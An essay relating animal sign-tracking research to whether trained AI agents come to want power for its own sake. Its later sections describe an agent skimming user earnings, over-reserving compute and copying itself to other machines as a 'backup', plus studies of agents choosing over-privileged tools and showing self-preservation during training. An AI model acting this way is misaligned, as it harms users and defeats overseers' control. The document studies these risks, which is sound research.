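# Does learned wanting of reward cues support convergent drives in trained agents, or only scattered proxy attachments?

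## Sign-tracking, cue-wanting and the idea of convergent drives

Animals that learn that a light or a lever predicts food often come to want the light or lever itself. They approach it, handle it and sometimes bite it, though none of this brings the food any sooner. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent tries actions, and a training algorithm strengthens those that lead to a high score, or reward. During training, the agent also encounters things that regularly come with reward. If it becomes attached to them as animals do, it might come to want broadly useful things, such as money, computing power or control over its surroundings, wherever it finds itself. Or it might come to want things peculiar to its own training, as a rat wants one lever. The difference matters to anyone worried about AI systems seeking power, because many differently trained agents that all want control pose a different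 problem from agents that each want something different.

### The lever and the food cup

Most of the animal evidence here comes from a single procedure, Pavlovian conditioned approach. Ivan Pavlov gave his dogs a signal before feeding them and measured their saliva. He kept the dogs in restraints, and Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) suggest in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* that he might otherwise have seen some of them walk up to the bell. In the 1930s the psychologist Karl Zener tried the procedure with unrestrained dogs. Some moved toward the bell before backing up to eat, while others kept watching the food pan.

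The modern version uses a rat in a small chamber with a food cup in the middle of one wall. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure used in their University of Michigan laboratory. A lever with a small light behind it slides out of the wall beside the cup and stays out for 8 seconds. When it retracts, the light goes off and a banana-flavoured pellet drops into the cup. The lever returns after a random wait of 30 to 150 seconds. Each rat gets one session a day for five days, and each session has 25 trials and lasts a little under 40 minutes. The pellet arrives whatever the rat does, whether it presses the lever, sits in a corner or sticks its head into the empty cup.

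By the fourth or fifth day, the rats have split into three groups. Some rush to the lever as soon as it appears and press, sniff and gnaw it until it retracts, and only then go for the pellet. Psychologists call these rats sign-trackers, because they go to the sign of reward. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the food cup when the lever appears, poke their heads in and wait. The intermediates do some of each, often within one trial. Rats learn sign-tracking and goal-tracking at about the same rate. Neither habit appeared in a group of 51 rats for which the lever and the pellets came at unrelated times.

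Meyer and colleagues describe older experiments that make it hard to believe sign-trackers are just confused about what earns the pellet. In one, from 1974, pigeons stood in a long box with a light at one end and a food dispenser at the other. When the light came on, the pigeons walked over and pecked it, even when the food was available so briefly that they missed the meal by making the trip. In other experiments, animals kept approaching the cue even though touching it cancelled the food. Accidental reward for pecking can't explain a habit that makes the animal lose the reward. The likelier explanation is that outside the laboratory a cue and its reward are usually in the same place, so a hungry bird does well to peck at a wormhole whether or not it can see the worm.

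### Scoring a rat

Most rats do at least a little of both, so researchers need a scale. The one that Meyer and colleagues proposed averages three measures, all taken while the lever is out:

- Response bias: (lever presses − cup entries) ÷ (lever presses + cup entries).
- Probability difference: the share of trials with a lever press, minus the share with a cup entry.
- Latency score: (average delay before the first cup entry − average delay before the first lever press) ÷ 8, where 8 is the number of seconds the lever stays out.

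Each measure runs from −1 (all cup) to +1 (all lever). The rat's final index is its average over days 4 and 5.

A hypothetical rat makes 60 lever presses and 20 cup entries in a session, so its response bias is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. It presses the lever on 20 of the 25 trials and enters the cup on 10, which gives a probability difference of 0.4. It takes an average of 3 seconds to reach the lever and 6 to reach the cup, for a latency score of 0.375. The three scores average about 0.43, so the rat counts as an intermediate on the usual cut-offs, even though it plainly prefers the lever.

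Those cut-offs are +0.5 or above for sign-trackers and −0.5 or below for goal-trackers. Meyer and colleagues chose them after examining the behaviour of 370 rats trial by trial. Rats beyond the cut-offs showed only one of the two behaviours on most trials, while rats between them usually showed both. In a pooled sample of 1,878 rats, 657 (35%) were sign-trackers, 650 (35%) were intermediates and 571 (30%) were goal-trackers.

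Roughly a third of rats become strongly attached to the lever, but that figure is specific to the lever, timing and rats used in the study. The paper describes its cut-offs as somewhat arbitrary, and other laboratories use ±0.25. The mix varied between batches of rats, even from one supplier, and hardship early in life raises the share of sign-trackers. The form of the cue also matters. When a tone replaces the lever, nearly every rat goes to the cup. Individual adult rats kept the same style over 22 days of training, but style can change over a lifetime. In *A Distinct Adolescent Profile for Activity and Dopamine Release*, Herring, Hafenbreidel and colleagues (2026) trained rats in adolescence and retested them as adults, and some of the goal-trackers had become sign-trackers.

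### What counts as wanting

Incentive salience is the motivational pull that makes a cue, such as a lever, attractive to an animal, as distinct from the knowledge that the cue predicts reward. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who helped develop the idea, calls this pull "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from conscious, reasoned desire and from pleasure (Berridge, 2018, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*). The case for separating it from pleasure began with rats' facial reactions to taste. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes much as human babies do. When researchers destroyed nearly all of the dopamine (a chemical messenger between brain cells) in rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food but still licked their lips at sweet tastes. Here, "cue-wanting" means behaviour that this pull drives, and the term implies nothing about what the animal feels.

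Meyer and colleagues list three properties that a cue must have to count as wanted, and each has its own test.

A wanted cue attracts the animal, and the lever trial itself tests this by showing whether the rat goes to the lever. Many studies test only this property. For example, in *Activation of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons promotes the attribution of incentive salience*, Rakowski, King and colleagues (2026) use approach to the cue, relative to approach to the cup, as their working definition of incentive salience.

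An animal will also work to get a wanted cue. To test this, experimenters replace the food cup with the lever and add two holes in the wall. A nose-poke into one hole brings out the lever for a few seconds. The other hole does nothing, and no food ever comes. A rat that keeps poking the first hole is working for the lever alone, which makes the lever a conditioned reinforcer, something an animal will work for because it once came with reward. Rats with higher index scores poked more, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.64 in two datasets.

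Finally, a wanted cue makes the animal seek the reward itself. In one test, researchers train a rat to work for food, withhold the food until the rat stops working, and then present the cue, a lever. The lever restarts food-seeking more strongly in sign-trackers than in goal-trackers. Drug researchers care about this property most because it resembles relapse.

A correlation of 0.62 means that the approach score accounts for a bit under 40% of the variation in how hard rats work for the lever. That is a strong relationship by the standards of behavioural research, but Meyer and colleagues say that the three properties need not occur together. Goal-trackers will also poke a hole to see the lever, though less than sign-trackers, so the two labels don't separate animals that want cues from animals that don't.

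### Prediction and wanting

The most direct evidence that wanting is more than prediction comes from research on dopamine. This evidence counts against the possibility that sign-trackers gnaw the lever only because they have learned its link to the pellet more strongly.

On a long-standing view, bursts of dopamine carry a reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Reinforcement-learning algorithms use the same quantity as a teaching signal. At each moment,

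error = reward now + value of what is coming next − value expected a moment ago.

Suppose a pellet is worth 1. On the first day the animal doesn't expect the pellet, so the error is 1 when it lands and 0 when the lever appears. Once the animal has learned the link, the lever's appearance raises the expected value from about 0 to about 1. That rise is an error of about 1, because the animal can't predict when the lever will appear. The pellet then arrives on schedule and produces no error. As the animal learns, the burst should therefore move from the pellet to the lever.

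Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, tested whether the dopamine burst shifts from the pellet to the cue in both kinds of rat. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region important for motivation, in two selectively bred lines of rats, one that reliably sign-tracks and one that reliably goal-tracks. The two lines learned their responses at the same speed, so if dopamine tracked how well an animal predicts the pellet, the burst should have shifted in both. It shifted only in the sign-trackers. In goal-trackers, the pellet kept producing a burst through all six sessions, as if it were still unexpected. The recordings came from only five rats in each line, but ordinary rats (six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers) showed the same pattern.

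In the same paper, Flagel and colleagues then blocked dopamine with a drug during the first seven sessions. Neither line of rats responded much under the drug. In the eighth session, without the drug, the goal-trackers went to the cup like rats that had never received it, so they had been learning even though the drug had kept them from showing it. The sign-trackers had not become attached to the lever. Flagel and colleagues conclude that an animal needs a working dopamine system to come to want a lever, but not to learn what the lever predicts.

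Defenders of prediction error have a good reply. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulated rat with two learning systems. The model-based system learns how the task works and reasons forward to the best action, which is to go straight to the cup. The model-free system doesn't reason ahead. It learns values from prediction errors and stores separate ones for the lever and the cup. Changing a single parameter that weights the two systems produces sign-trackers at one end and goal-trackers at the other. The model can also account for the odd dopamine pattern. The cup stays in the chamber between trials, and a rat that visits it then finds it empty. This keeps lowering the cup's value, so the next pellet is again better than expected. The lever is removed between trials, so its value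 doesn't fall in this way.

The model predicts that with shorter waits between trials, rats would have less time to be disappointed by the empty cup, so they should goal-track more and their dopamine burst at the pellet should fade. Nobody had set out to test this, but *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval* (Lee, Gentry and colleagues, 2018) compared average waits of 60 seconds (7 rats) and 120 seconds (12 rats). The short-wait rats goal-tracked more, at least early in training, and their dopamine showed the textbook pattern of a burst at the lever and none at the pellet. The long-wait rats sign-tracked more and had bursts at both. The model didn't predict the long-wait rats' larger burst at the lever, so it is incomplete, but the experiment weakens the claim that goal-trackers' dopamine can't be a prediction error.

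Later work hasn't settled the dispute. Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, found that rats needed D1 dopamine receptors even to learn to go to the cup at the sound of a click, so the claim that goal-tracking needs no dopamine is too strong as a general rule. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine also follows errors in predicting neutral cues with no value to the animal, which fits a teaching signal better than a pure signal of wanting. On the other hand, Herring and colleagues used a newer fluorescent method and again saw much more dopamine at the lever in sign-trackers. They couldn't compare dopamine at the pellet, because the signal often dropped out while the rats ate.

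The two camps disagree less than they seem to. *How Dopamine Shapes Risky Reward Behaviors*, in Neuroscience News, reported a 2025 experiment at the University of Pittsburgh that used light to switch off rats' dopamine neurons at the moment the pellet arrived. The rats failed to learn sign-tracking but learned goal-tracking normally. Because the dopamine signal comes with the reward and changes how the animal later responds to the cue, it looks a lot like a teaching signal, and it seems to teach attachment to the cue. Heck and colleagues favour a similar combination, in which cues acquire their pull through prediction errors. Either way, an animal can know what a lever predicts without being drawn to the lever.

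One experiment suggests that wanting isn't just a stored record of past reward either. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to shrink away from the lever. Injections then made them salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, they ran to it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again, though nothing in their history had made it worth approaching. Rats that had earlier tested as goal-trackers did this too.

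In their rat simulations, Lesaint and colleagues also tried the standard kind of model-free learner, which assigns a value to each whole situation rather than to each object in it. Combined with the model-based system, it never produced a sign-tracker, because both systems learned to go straight to the cup. Apparently, learning from reward produces cue-wanting only if the learner also assigns value to separate parts of a situation. Modern agents use neural networks that divide up their inputs in ways nobody specifies beforehand, so whether they meet this condition has to be tested.

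### Convergent drives and proxy attachments

The worry about power comes from the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is unrelated to the research on rats. The thesis is that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival. For example, people who want to open a bakery, sail around the world or pay for a parent's care all have reason to save money. "Power" here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from one's present position. Formal results make the thesis precise for some idealized agents.

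Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents have reason to do, but it is easily mistaken for a claim about what they want. Suppose three people each keep money in a drawer. The first is saving to go sailing, and can stop if a friend gives her a boat. The second is a miser who wants the money itself and keeps saving with nothing to spend it on. The third keeps the first banknote he ever earned and wouldn't swap it for a new one of the same value. You can't tell from the money alone why each of them keeps it.

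The sailor's case is power-seeking as part of a plan. It requires foresight and ends when the plan no longer needs the power. If agents with quite different training all came to share the miser's motive, it would be a convergent drive, which is a motive to get broadly useful means for their own sake. The man with the banknote has a proxy attachment, a motive aimed at some feature that happened to go with reward in one agent's training. The sign-tracking rat also has a proxy attachment, because it wants a particular lever that is of no use for anything else.

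An AI agent could fall into any of these categories. For example, a warehouse robot that hoards battery charge may have predicted that its next job will be long. It may hoard charge on every job, including those where charge doesn't help. Or it may be drawn to the charging dock because a green light came on there just before most of its rewards, in which case it would follow the light if someone moved it. A single observation of the robot at the dock fits all three explanations, but we can distinguish them by changing the situation and seeing what the robot follows.

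Money also shows why the rat evidence doesn't settle the matter by itself. A coin is a kind of cue, since it comes before many different rewards, and people certainly seem to want it. If power or resources can play that role in an agent's training, cue-wanting might itself produce agents that want them for their own sake, as a miser wants money. But no distinct cue appears when a rat has more options than before, and it is far from obvious that a learner can become attached to something so abstract in the way it becomes attached to a lever.

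There are three main readings of what cue-wanting implies for trained agents. On the scattered-attachments reading, agents come to want whatever local features accompanied reward in their own training, so their wants differ from agent to agent and seldom amount to wanting power. On the convergent-drive reading, resources and control accompany reward in so many kinds of training that agents with very different histories come to want them for their own sake. On the planning reading, even if the attachments are scattered, nearly any of them gives an agent a reason to get power once it can plan.

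## The case that cue-wanting produces scattered attachments

Knowing what reward an animal was trained with is often not enough to predict what it will come to want. Two cues can predict the same food pellet equally reliably, yet a rat will rush to one and leave the other alone. After identical training, some rats can be attached to a lever that signals food while others are not. If learners came to want whatever helps them get reward, their wants could be predicted fairly well from the reward. Defenders of the scattered-attachments reading expect the wants of trained AI agents to be as hard to predict as those of animals.

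### One pellet, two cues

The cleanest evidence comes from rats that learn about a lever and a tone in the same sessions. In *Dynamic Encoding of Incentive Salience in the Ventral Pallidum*, Ahrens, Ferguson and colleagues (2018) gave rats 20 lever trials and 20 tone trials a day, in random order. Each cue lasted 8 seconds and was followed by a banana pellet. Twelve of the rats sign-tracked the lever but went to the cup when the tone played. By the end they went to the cup about as reliably as they went to the lever, and just as fast, so they had learned what the tone meant. Six goal-trackers went to the cup for both cues.

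Ahrens and colleagues also recorded from 424 neurons in the ventral pallidum, a brain region that earlier work had tied to incentive salience. In sign-trackers, the lever strongly changed firing for as long as it was out. The tone had no such effect in those rats, and in goal-trackers the two cues produced the same firing. They also cite an earlier experiment in which sign-trackers could hear the lever slide out but couldn't see or touch it, and their dopamine response shrank to look like a goal-tracker's.

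Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014) found that a cue's form can influence how much rats come to want it. They cite evidence that rats don't readily approach a sound that signals food, even though they can tell where it comes from, so they tested whether rats would work for a tone instead. In one experiment, 47 rats got a lever and a tone together before every pellet, so both cues predicted food equally well. The rats could then poke their noses into a hole for 3 seconds of the tone and, in a later session, for 3 seconds of the lever. They worked for both, but harder for the lever. The tone was always tested first, which may explain part of that gap. Test order less easily explains why rats with higher sign-tracking scores worked harder for the lever but no harder for the tone.

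This limits the case, because the tone didn't attract the rats but they still worked for it, and sign-trackers and goal-trackers did so equally. So it would be wrong to say that rats want the lever but not the tone. The experiments do support the claim that a cue's form affects how strongly it motivates rats, and in what way, even when its predictive value stays the same. Meyer and colleagues leave open how much of the lever's advantage comes from its movement and how much from rats being able to grab it.

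The form of the reward also matters. Sign-tracking studies mostly use pellets. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* used sugar water and found no pure sign-trackers. It suggests that the liquid may be one reason, since a rat can't easily separate it from the cup that holds it. Kearns and Weiss (2004) found that rats wouldn't approach a lever that signalled cocaine, though rats readily press a lever to get the drug. Other laboratories have since seen rats sign-track cocaine cues, so the failure probably reflects something about that procedure. This slightly favours the view that cue-wanting produces scattered attachments, because the drug's value alone couldn't have predicted whether rats would become attached to its cue.

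### Two cues in a row

Outside the laboratory, cues usually come in sequences. Someone has money in hand, then reaches the bakery, then smells the bread. Earlier cues in such a sequence tend to be more general, since money can buy many things while the smell of bread predicts only bread. Cue-wanting might therefore lead to wanting general means by itself if the wanting always shifted back to the earliest reliable predictor, but wants would stay tied to particular rewards if it remained on the last cue before the reward.

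When the cues are sounds, rats want the later one more. Meyer and colleagues played rats a tone and a burst of white noise before each pellet, each lasting 2 seconds and followed by a 2-second pause, and varied which sound came first from rat to rat. Afterwards, the rats nose-poked more for whichever sound had come later. Sign-trackers poked more than goal-trackers overall, but both favoured the later sound. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar experiment in which two cues preceded a squirt of sugar solution. Rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second cue than the first. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the first cue carries most of the information about the reward, while the second triggers most of the wanting. But the rats could also have been timing their visits to the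 sugar's arrival, so Meyer and colleagues' result is better evidence.

Rats that see two levers one after the other tend to favour the earlier one, although both become somewhat attractive. This is about the strongest support here for the idea that learned wants drift toward general means, but the support is limited because the preferred object is still a particular lever, presented only a few seconds before the other. The animals' behaviour so far doesn't show a simple rule that the earliest or most general cue wins.

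### The same training, different rats

Some of the variation among rats that get the same training is inherited. Serrano-Barroso, Vargas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sign and goal tracker rats process differently the incentive salience of a conditioned stimulus* that rats from a line bred as "high responders" sign-track, while rats from a "low responder" line goal-track. The breeders chose the parents by how actively they explored an unfamiliar place, and weren't trying to change how rats treat levers.

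Where the rats come from matters too. In *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, Roughley and Killcross used Wistar rats from a single Australian supplier. In their experience, more than 95% of these rats reliably sign-track a lever, compared with a third of the rats in the large pooled sample. The comparison is loose, because their rats were also hungry and the rats in the Michigan studies generally weren't, but it does show that knowing a rat was trained on a lever isn't enough to predict whether it will sign-track.

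Upbringing also affects sign-tracking. Joshua Beckmann and Michael Bardo reported in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Attribution of Incentive Salience to a Food-Associated Stimulus* (2012) that rats raised with companions and a changing supply of objects sign-tracked less than rats raised alone. A lever may be less exciting to a rat that grew up with more interesting objects.

Hunger can also change an animal's style. Serrano-Barroso and colleagues trained young rats for four sessions with free access to food, then cut their rations until they were down to 90% of their weight and trained them for four more. The seven goal-trackers aged 8 to 9 weeks switched to the lever, pressing it more and visiting the food cup less. The seven aged 4 to 5 weeks did more of both and became intermediates, and they kept this pattern after the experimenters restored free food. The groups are small, so the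 difference between the ages needs replicating.

Some rats switch from goal-tracking to sign-tracking after much longer training. Villaruel and Chaudhri (2016), in *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience to a Pavlovian Alcohol Cue*, pooled five experiments in which a lever came out for 10 seconds before a small serving of 15% alcohol. Of 76 rats, 13 began as goal-trackers and had become sign-trackers by the last third of the 24 sessions. An experiment that stopped after a week would have misclassified them. From session 15 onward, they pressed the lever as much as the original sign-trackers did. In two of four later tests, the converts that took part poked a hole more when doing so brought out the lever, while the remaining goal-trackers did not do this in any test. The laboratory had first noticed the shift in *The attribution of incentive salience to Pavlovian alcohol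 cues*, whose rats are among the 76. Villaruel and Chaudhri suspect that repeated exposure to alcohol may have driven the change, in which case food might not produce it.

The rats differ in whether they want the lever, and how much, but the ones that want something mostly want the same thing, because the experimenters gave them all the same lever. Different trainings should produce attachments to different objects, but within one training the objects may be quite uniform and only the strength of attachment may vary. So a thousand AI agents trained in the same environment might well share an odd attachment, and copies of a single agent certainly would.

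### Wanting that costs the animal food

The pigeons in the long box, which missed their grain to peck at a light, come from the 1974 monograph *Sign-Tracking*, in which Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins named the behaviour. In an earlier experiment, pecking lost the birds their food even more directly. In *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon* (1969), David and Harriet Williams lit up a small disc, or key, for a few seconds before giving a pigeon grain. The grain came only if the bird left the key alone, because a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Pigeons went on pecking anyway.

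A bird that pecks on 60 of 100 trials eats 40 times, whereas a bird that never pecked would eat 100 times. Neither a want for resources in general nor a want for control, in the sense of being able to get what you want, can explain the 60 pecks, because each one loses the bird food it would otherwise have had. The pecking makes sense only if the bird is drawn to the lit key itself. A bird that cared only about food would have many trials in which to learn what its pecks do, and it would be rewarded every time it happened to hold back, so a defender of general drives can't easily attribute the pecking to slow learning.

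The pull of a cue also lags behind changes in what the cue predicts. Iliescu, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning*, gave 16 rats two levers, only one of which came before food. After 12 days they swapped the levers' roles. Over the next two days, the rats' visits to the food cup shifted toward the lever that now came before food, while their lever-pressing hardly changed. This was true of both rats that mostly sign-tracked and rats that mostly goal-tracked. A single rat could therefore have up-to-date expectations about the food and still press the lever that no longer predicted it.

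Iliescu and colleagues explain this as a habit, a direct link from seeing the lever to pressing it, which doesn't require the rat to want the lever. Habit probably explains some of this behavior, but it can't explain all of it, because a habit of pressing levers doesn't account for rats poking their noses into a hole to make a lever appear.

These results are compatible with a general want alongside the local one. The pigeon is presumably still hungry, and it eats the grain on trials where it leaves the key alone. The experiments show that a cue can attract an animal strongly enough to override its interest in food, and that this attraction is specific to the cue.

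### Shard theory

In AI safety, the closest idea to this reading is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). They begin with a baby who happens to drink some juice. The sweet taste triggers a reward signal in the brain, which strengthens whatever mental activity led to the drink, such as reaching for a pouch in plain view. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is more likely to reach. After many such episodes, the baby has what Pope and Turner call a shard, a piece of mental machinery that past rewards built and that becomes active in situations like the ones where those rewards occurred. On this theory, a person's values are a large collection of shards, each tied to its own contexts, and the person acts on whichever are active and strong at the time.

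Turner drew out what this implies for AI in a companion essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Turner argues that reward shapes the agent, and that what the agent ends up wanting depends on what it was perceiving and computing when the rewards came. It may therefore not want reward itself, though people often assume it will. For example, a robot rewarded for delivering parcels might acquire a pull toward front doors in the suburbs and another toward reception desks in office blocks, without ever wanting "deliveries", let alone reward. If it were trained in a city with lockers, it might acquire different attachments.

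The animal experiments are useful support for the step from reward to local attachments. Reward seems to have left the rat that gnaws a lever with an attachment tied to one context, not with a plan to maximize pellets. But the mechanism differs from the one in shard theory, where reward strengthens the activity that came before it. The pigeons in the 1969 experiment never got grain after a peck, so if learning only strengthened whatever preceded reward, they would have learned to stand still. Their attachment must have come from the pairing of light and grain on the trials when they didn't peck.

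Most reinforcement-learning algorithms do strengthen what precedes reward and weaken what precedes its absence. With enough varied experience, an agent trained this way should usually lose a habit that reduces its reward as directly as the pigeons' pecking did, so the omission experiments don't transfer simply to AI. The attachments to expect in trained agents are those that reduce reward little or not at all during training and become visible only when conditions change. Experiments on AI agents have looked for them under such changed conditions.

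Shard theory also doesn't require shards to be narrow or different in every agent. Two agents that get similar rewards in similar surroundings should develop similar shards. If having money or options regularly preceded reward, the theory would allow a shard to form around that. In shard theory, values grow out of an agent's reinforcement history, so concluding that they will be scattered requires facts about those histories.

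### Whether a network would do this at all

Rats and pigeons treat a food cue much as they treat food, and rats tend to lick a lever that signals a liquid and bite one that signals a solid. This looks like an inherited feeding response directed at the cue. Heck (2026) similarly argues that uncertain cues attract animals and people more strongly than reliable ones because of an old mechanism that pushes organisms to explore when the world is unpredictable. If sign-tracking is an inherited foraging behavior, there is no reason to expect it in a network trained from scratch, which has no foraging ancestors, and we can learn little about AI from the animal evidence.

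Researchers can test how closely the behaviour depends on foraging by looking for it in people, with rewards that nobody eats. In *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol*, Heck, Lesenfants and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 159 volunteers as they watched a screen. A patterned rectangle, the sign, appeared for 3 seconds at one end of the screen. Four times out of five, a coin worth 5 or 10 points then appeared at the other end, on a second rectangle that was always visible. The points earned only badges. The team scored the volunteers much as others score rats, but used the time spent looking at each rectangle instead of lever presses and cup entries.

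A statistical analysis of eye movements classified 14% of the volunteers as sign-trackers, 57% as goal-trackers and 29% as in between. So only a small minority kept looking at a sign that has nothing to do with food. This is also a weak form of the behaviour, because looking at a rectangle takes almost no effort and nobody tested whether the volunteers would work to see it. A separate experiment with 138 people used a picture of a lever that moved when they looked at it, and its results were inconclusive.

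The sign-trackers in the main study didn't drink significantly more than the others, though an earlier study from the same laboratory had found that they did. When Heck and colleagues showed the volunteers pairs of pictures, one with alcohol and one without, sign-trackers looked first at the alcohol somewhat more often than the in-between group, but the difference from goal-trackers wasn't statistically significant. So if gaze-based sign-tracking reflects a deep trait, it doesn't yet measure that trait well.

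Other research on people gives the idea more support, though the results are mixed. *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT), instrumental outcome devaluation, and reward-related attentional capture*, a paper on impulsivity, describes reward cues that draw people's attention even when this interferes with what they are trying to do. *When cues take the wheel*, a review covering alcohol, binge eating, gambling and video games, finds that reward cues can sway people's choices even after the reward has lost its value, but that the effect is inconsistent across tasks and samples. In *From skinner box to daily life*, people rated cues and rewards as they went about their days. On average they rated the two as equally attractive, and differences emerged only when the researchers accounted for traits such as impulsivity.

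So the pull of cues extends well beyond food and gnawing. That answers a narrow version of the foraging objection but not the broad one. Better human experiments won't answer the broad version either, because people evolved too.

Scattered attachments require only that a learner store value for particular features of its training, not that it show the full animal behaviour. The rat that Lesaint and colleagues simulated had no evolutionary history either, and it could still become a sign-tracker. According to the modellers, the value it stored for the lever also explains why sign-trackers work harder than goal-trackers to make the lever appear. But the modellers built in the division between lever and cup, which in a real rat presumably comes partly from evolution.

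A network may therefore lack an inherited sense of what counts as a thing to approach more than it lacks the wanting itself. It might become attached to things people would hardly notice, such as a texture, a turn of phrase or the layout of a test file. Its attachments would then be at least as scattered as a rat's, unless its own categories happened to include one as broad as having many options open.

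### A general taste for cues

One could also accept that agents form these attachments but dispute that they are scattered. Villaruel and Chaudhri cite several studies in which rats that had sign-tracked a food lever were later more drawn than goal-trackers to cues for cocaine or an opiate. These rats seem generally susceptible to cues, whatever the reward. If training could give an AI agent a similarly broad disposition, describing its attachments as unrelated would be misleading.

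Some of the drug experiments by Meyer and colleagues support the same conclusion. Amphetamine made rats work harder for both a tone and a lever, and the increase was about the same in sign-trackers and goal-trackers. A drug that causes stress also affected the two groups about equally when they worked for a light that had been paired with cocaine. These results suggest that a single mechanism in the brain may strengthen many different wants at once.

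There is good evidence against a fully general disposition, however. Patitucci, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats*, trained 32 hungry rats with two levers, one that signalled food pellets and one that signalled sugar water. On each lever, a rat's preference for the lever or the food well was very steady from one block of training to the next, but whether a rat sign-tracked for pellets did not predict whether it would sign-track for sugar. The data favoured no relation over a relation by a factor of about 4 to 5, which is moderate evidence. A second experiment suggested that a rat's preference depended partly on how much it liked the particular reward. The more a rat liked the sugar, judging by how it licked, the more it went to the food well instead of the lever.

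These results are in tension with the drug studies. One possible explanation is that Patitucci and colleagues split their rats into two halves, so many fairly neutral animals counted as sign-trackers or goal-trackers, while researchers who study drug cues often compare only the clear cases. A modest general tendency could show up in a comparison of clear cases but not in a comparison of halves. Testing this would take a large study that uses several rewards and includes every rat.

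Even if the disposition to want reward cues turns out to be general, training would still determine which cues an agent wants. Two people may both be born collectors, but if one collects stamps and the other collects teapots, they don't want the same thing, and neither wants power. A general disposition to want cues would become a convergent drive only if the same cue accompanied reward in nearly every agent's training, as money does in human lives.

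## The case that training produces a want for power and resources as such

Alex Turner, who helped devise shard theory, argued in 2024 that AI agents could come to want power as people come to want money, because it accompanies so many rewards. An agent trained on many kinds of tasks would then seek power for its own sake, in addition to any power its plans required. If Turner is right, learning to want reward cues could give very different agents the same drive.

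### Turner's argument

The argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to work on their own and finish tasks reliably.
2. Training will strengthen behaviour that finishes tasks reliably, and that behaviour will carry over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI will finish those tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reward its power-gaining actions again and again.
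6. The circuits that this strengthens, meaning the parts of the network that produced those actions, will favour gaining power for the AI itself and not only for the user.

Turner concludes that the AI will seek power for itself when it can. The last premise is likely in one version of the argument but has only a decent chance of being true in another.

In Turner's mild example, an agent reserves a little more computing time than its experiments need, bargains hard enough to damage business relationships, and skims some of the user's earnings into its own Bitcoin wallet. Apart from the skimming, each decision could pass for an honest mistake. In a more dangerous version, the agent copies itself to other computers as a backup and says this is the best way to serve the user. It can do this without a secret long-term scheme, and it may even care about the user.

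Turner compares a learned want for power to flattery in chatbots. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, and flattery wins approval whether the subject is poetry or tax, so training might strengthen flattery in general. The comparison helps show how one strategy could earn reward across many tasks. But almost every conversation includes someone to flatter, and it isn't clear that nearly as many training tasks offer a chance to gain power.

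All six premises are empirical, and some are much more certain than others. The first is hardly in doubt, because companies already build agents to finish tasks unsupervised. The third depends on what "many" means and on what counts as power. Booking a flight, for example, takes a card number, which is a very narrow resource. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes computer tasks in which an agent can take a shortcut that preserves its resources or its options. Such tasks clearly exist, but the benchmark was built to contain them, so it isn't evidence of how common they are in training.

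There is better evidence that agents will use more power than a job needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven language models on 544 simulated office and computing tasks. In each task, the agent had six tools that could do the job, three ordinary and three with more authority than necessary. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent could file the usual personnel form or write directly to the company database and skip all the checks. The first call to an ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. Six of the eleven models used a high-authority tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for a small model, Qwen3-8B, but under 10% for three others.

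The same experiments support the premise that rewarded ways of working carry over to new tasks. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of restrained tool use, then rewarded it for finishing jobs with ordinary tools. On tasks it hadn't seen, its rate of excessive authority fell to 27%. The training taught restraint, but there is no obvious reason rewarding the opposite habit wouldn't generalize as well.

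Whether reinforcement learning makes power-seeking more common is less clear. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measured how often a language model, OLMo-3, showed behaviours such as self-preservation, resource acquisition and resistance to oversight during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The rate was 25.0% before this stage, rose to 46.1% around step 200, and had fallen to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a larger version, it fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. So reinforcement learning doesn't push the rate steadily upward by itself. But these problems, usually in mathematics and coding, seldom require the model to acquire anything, so the result is little evidence about training in which gaining power earns the reward.

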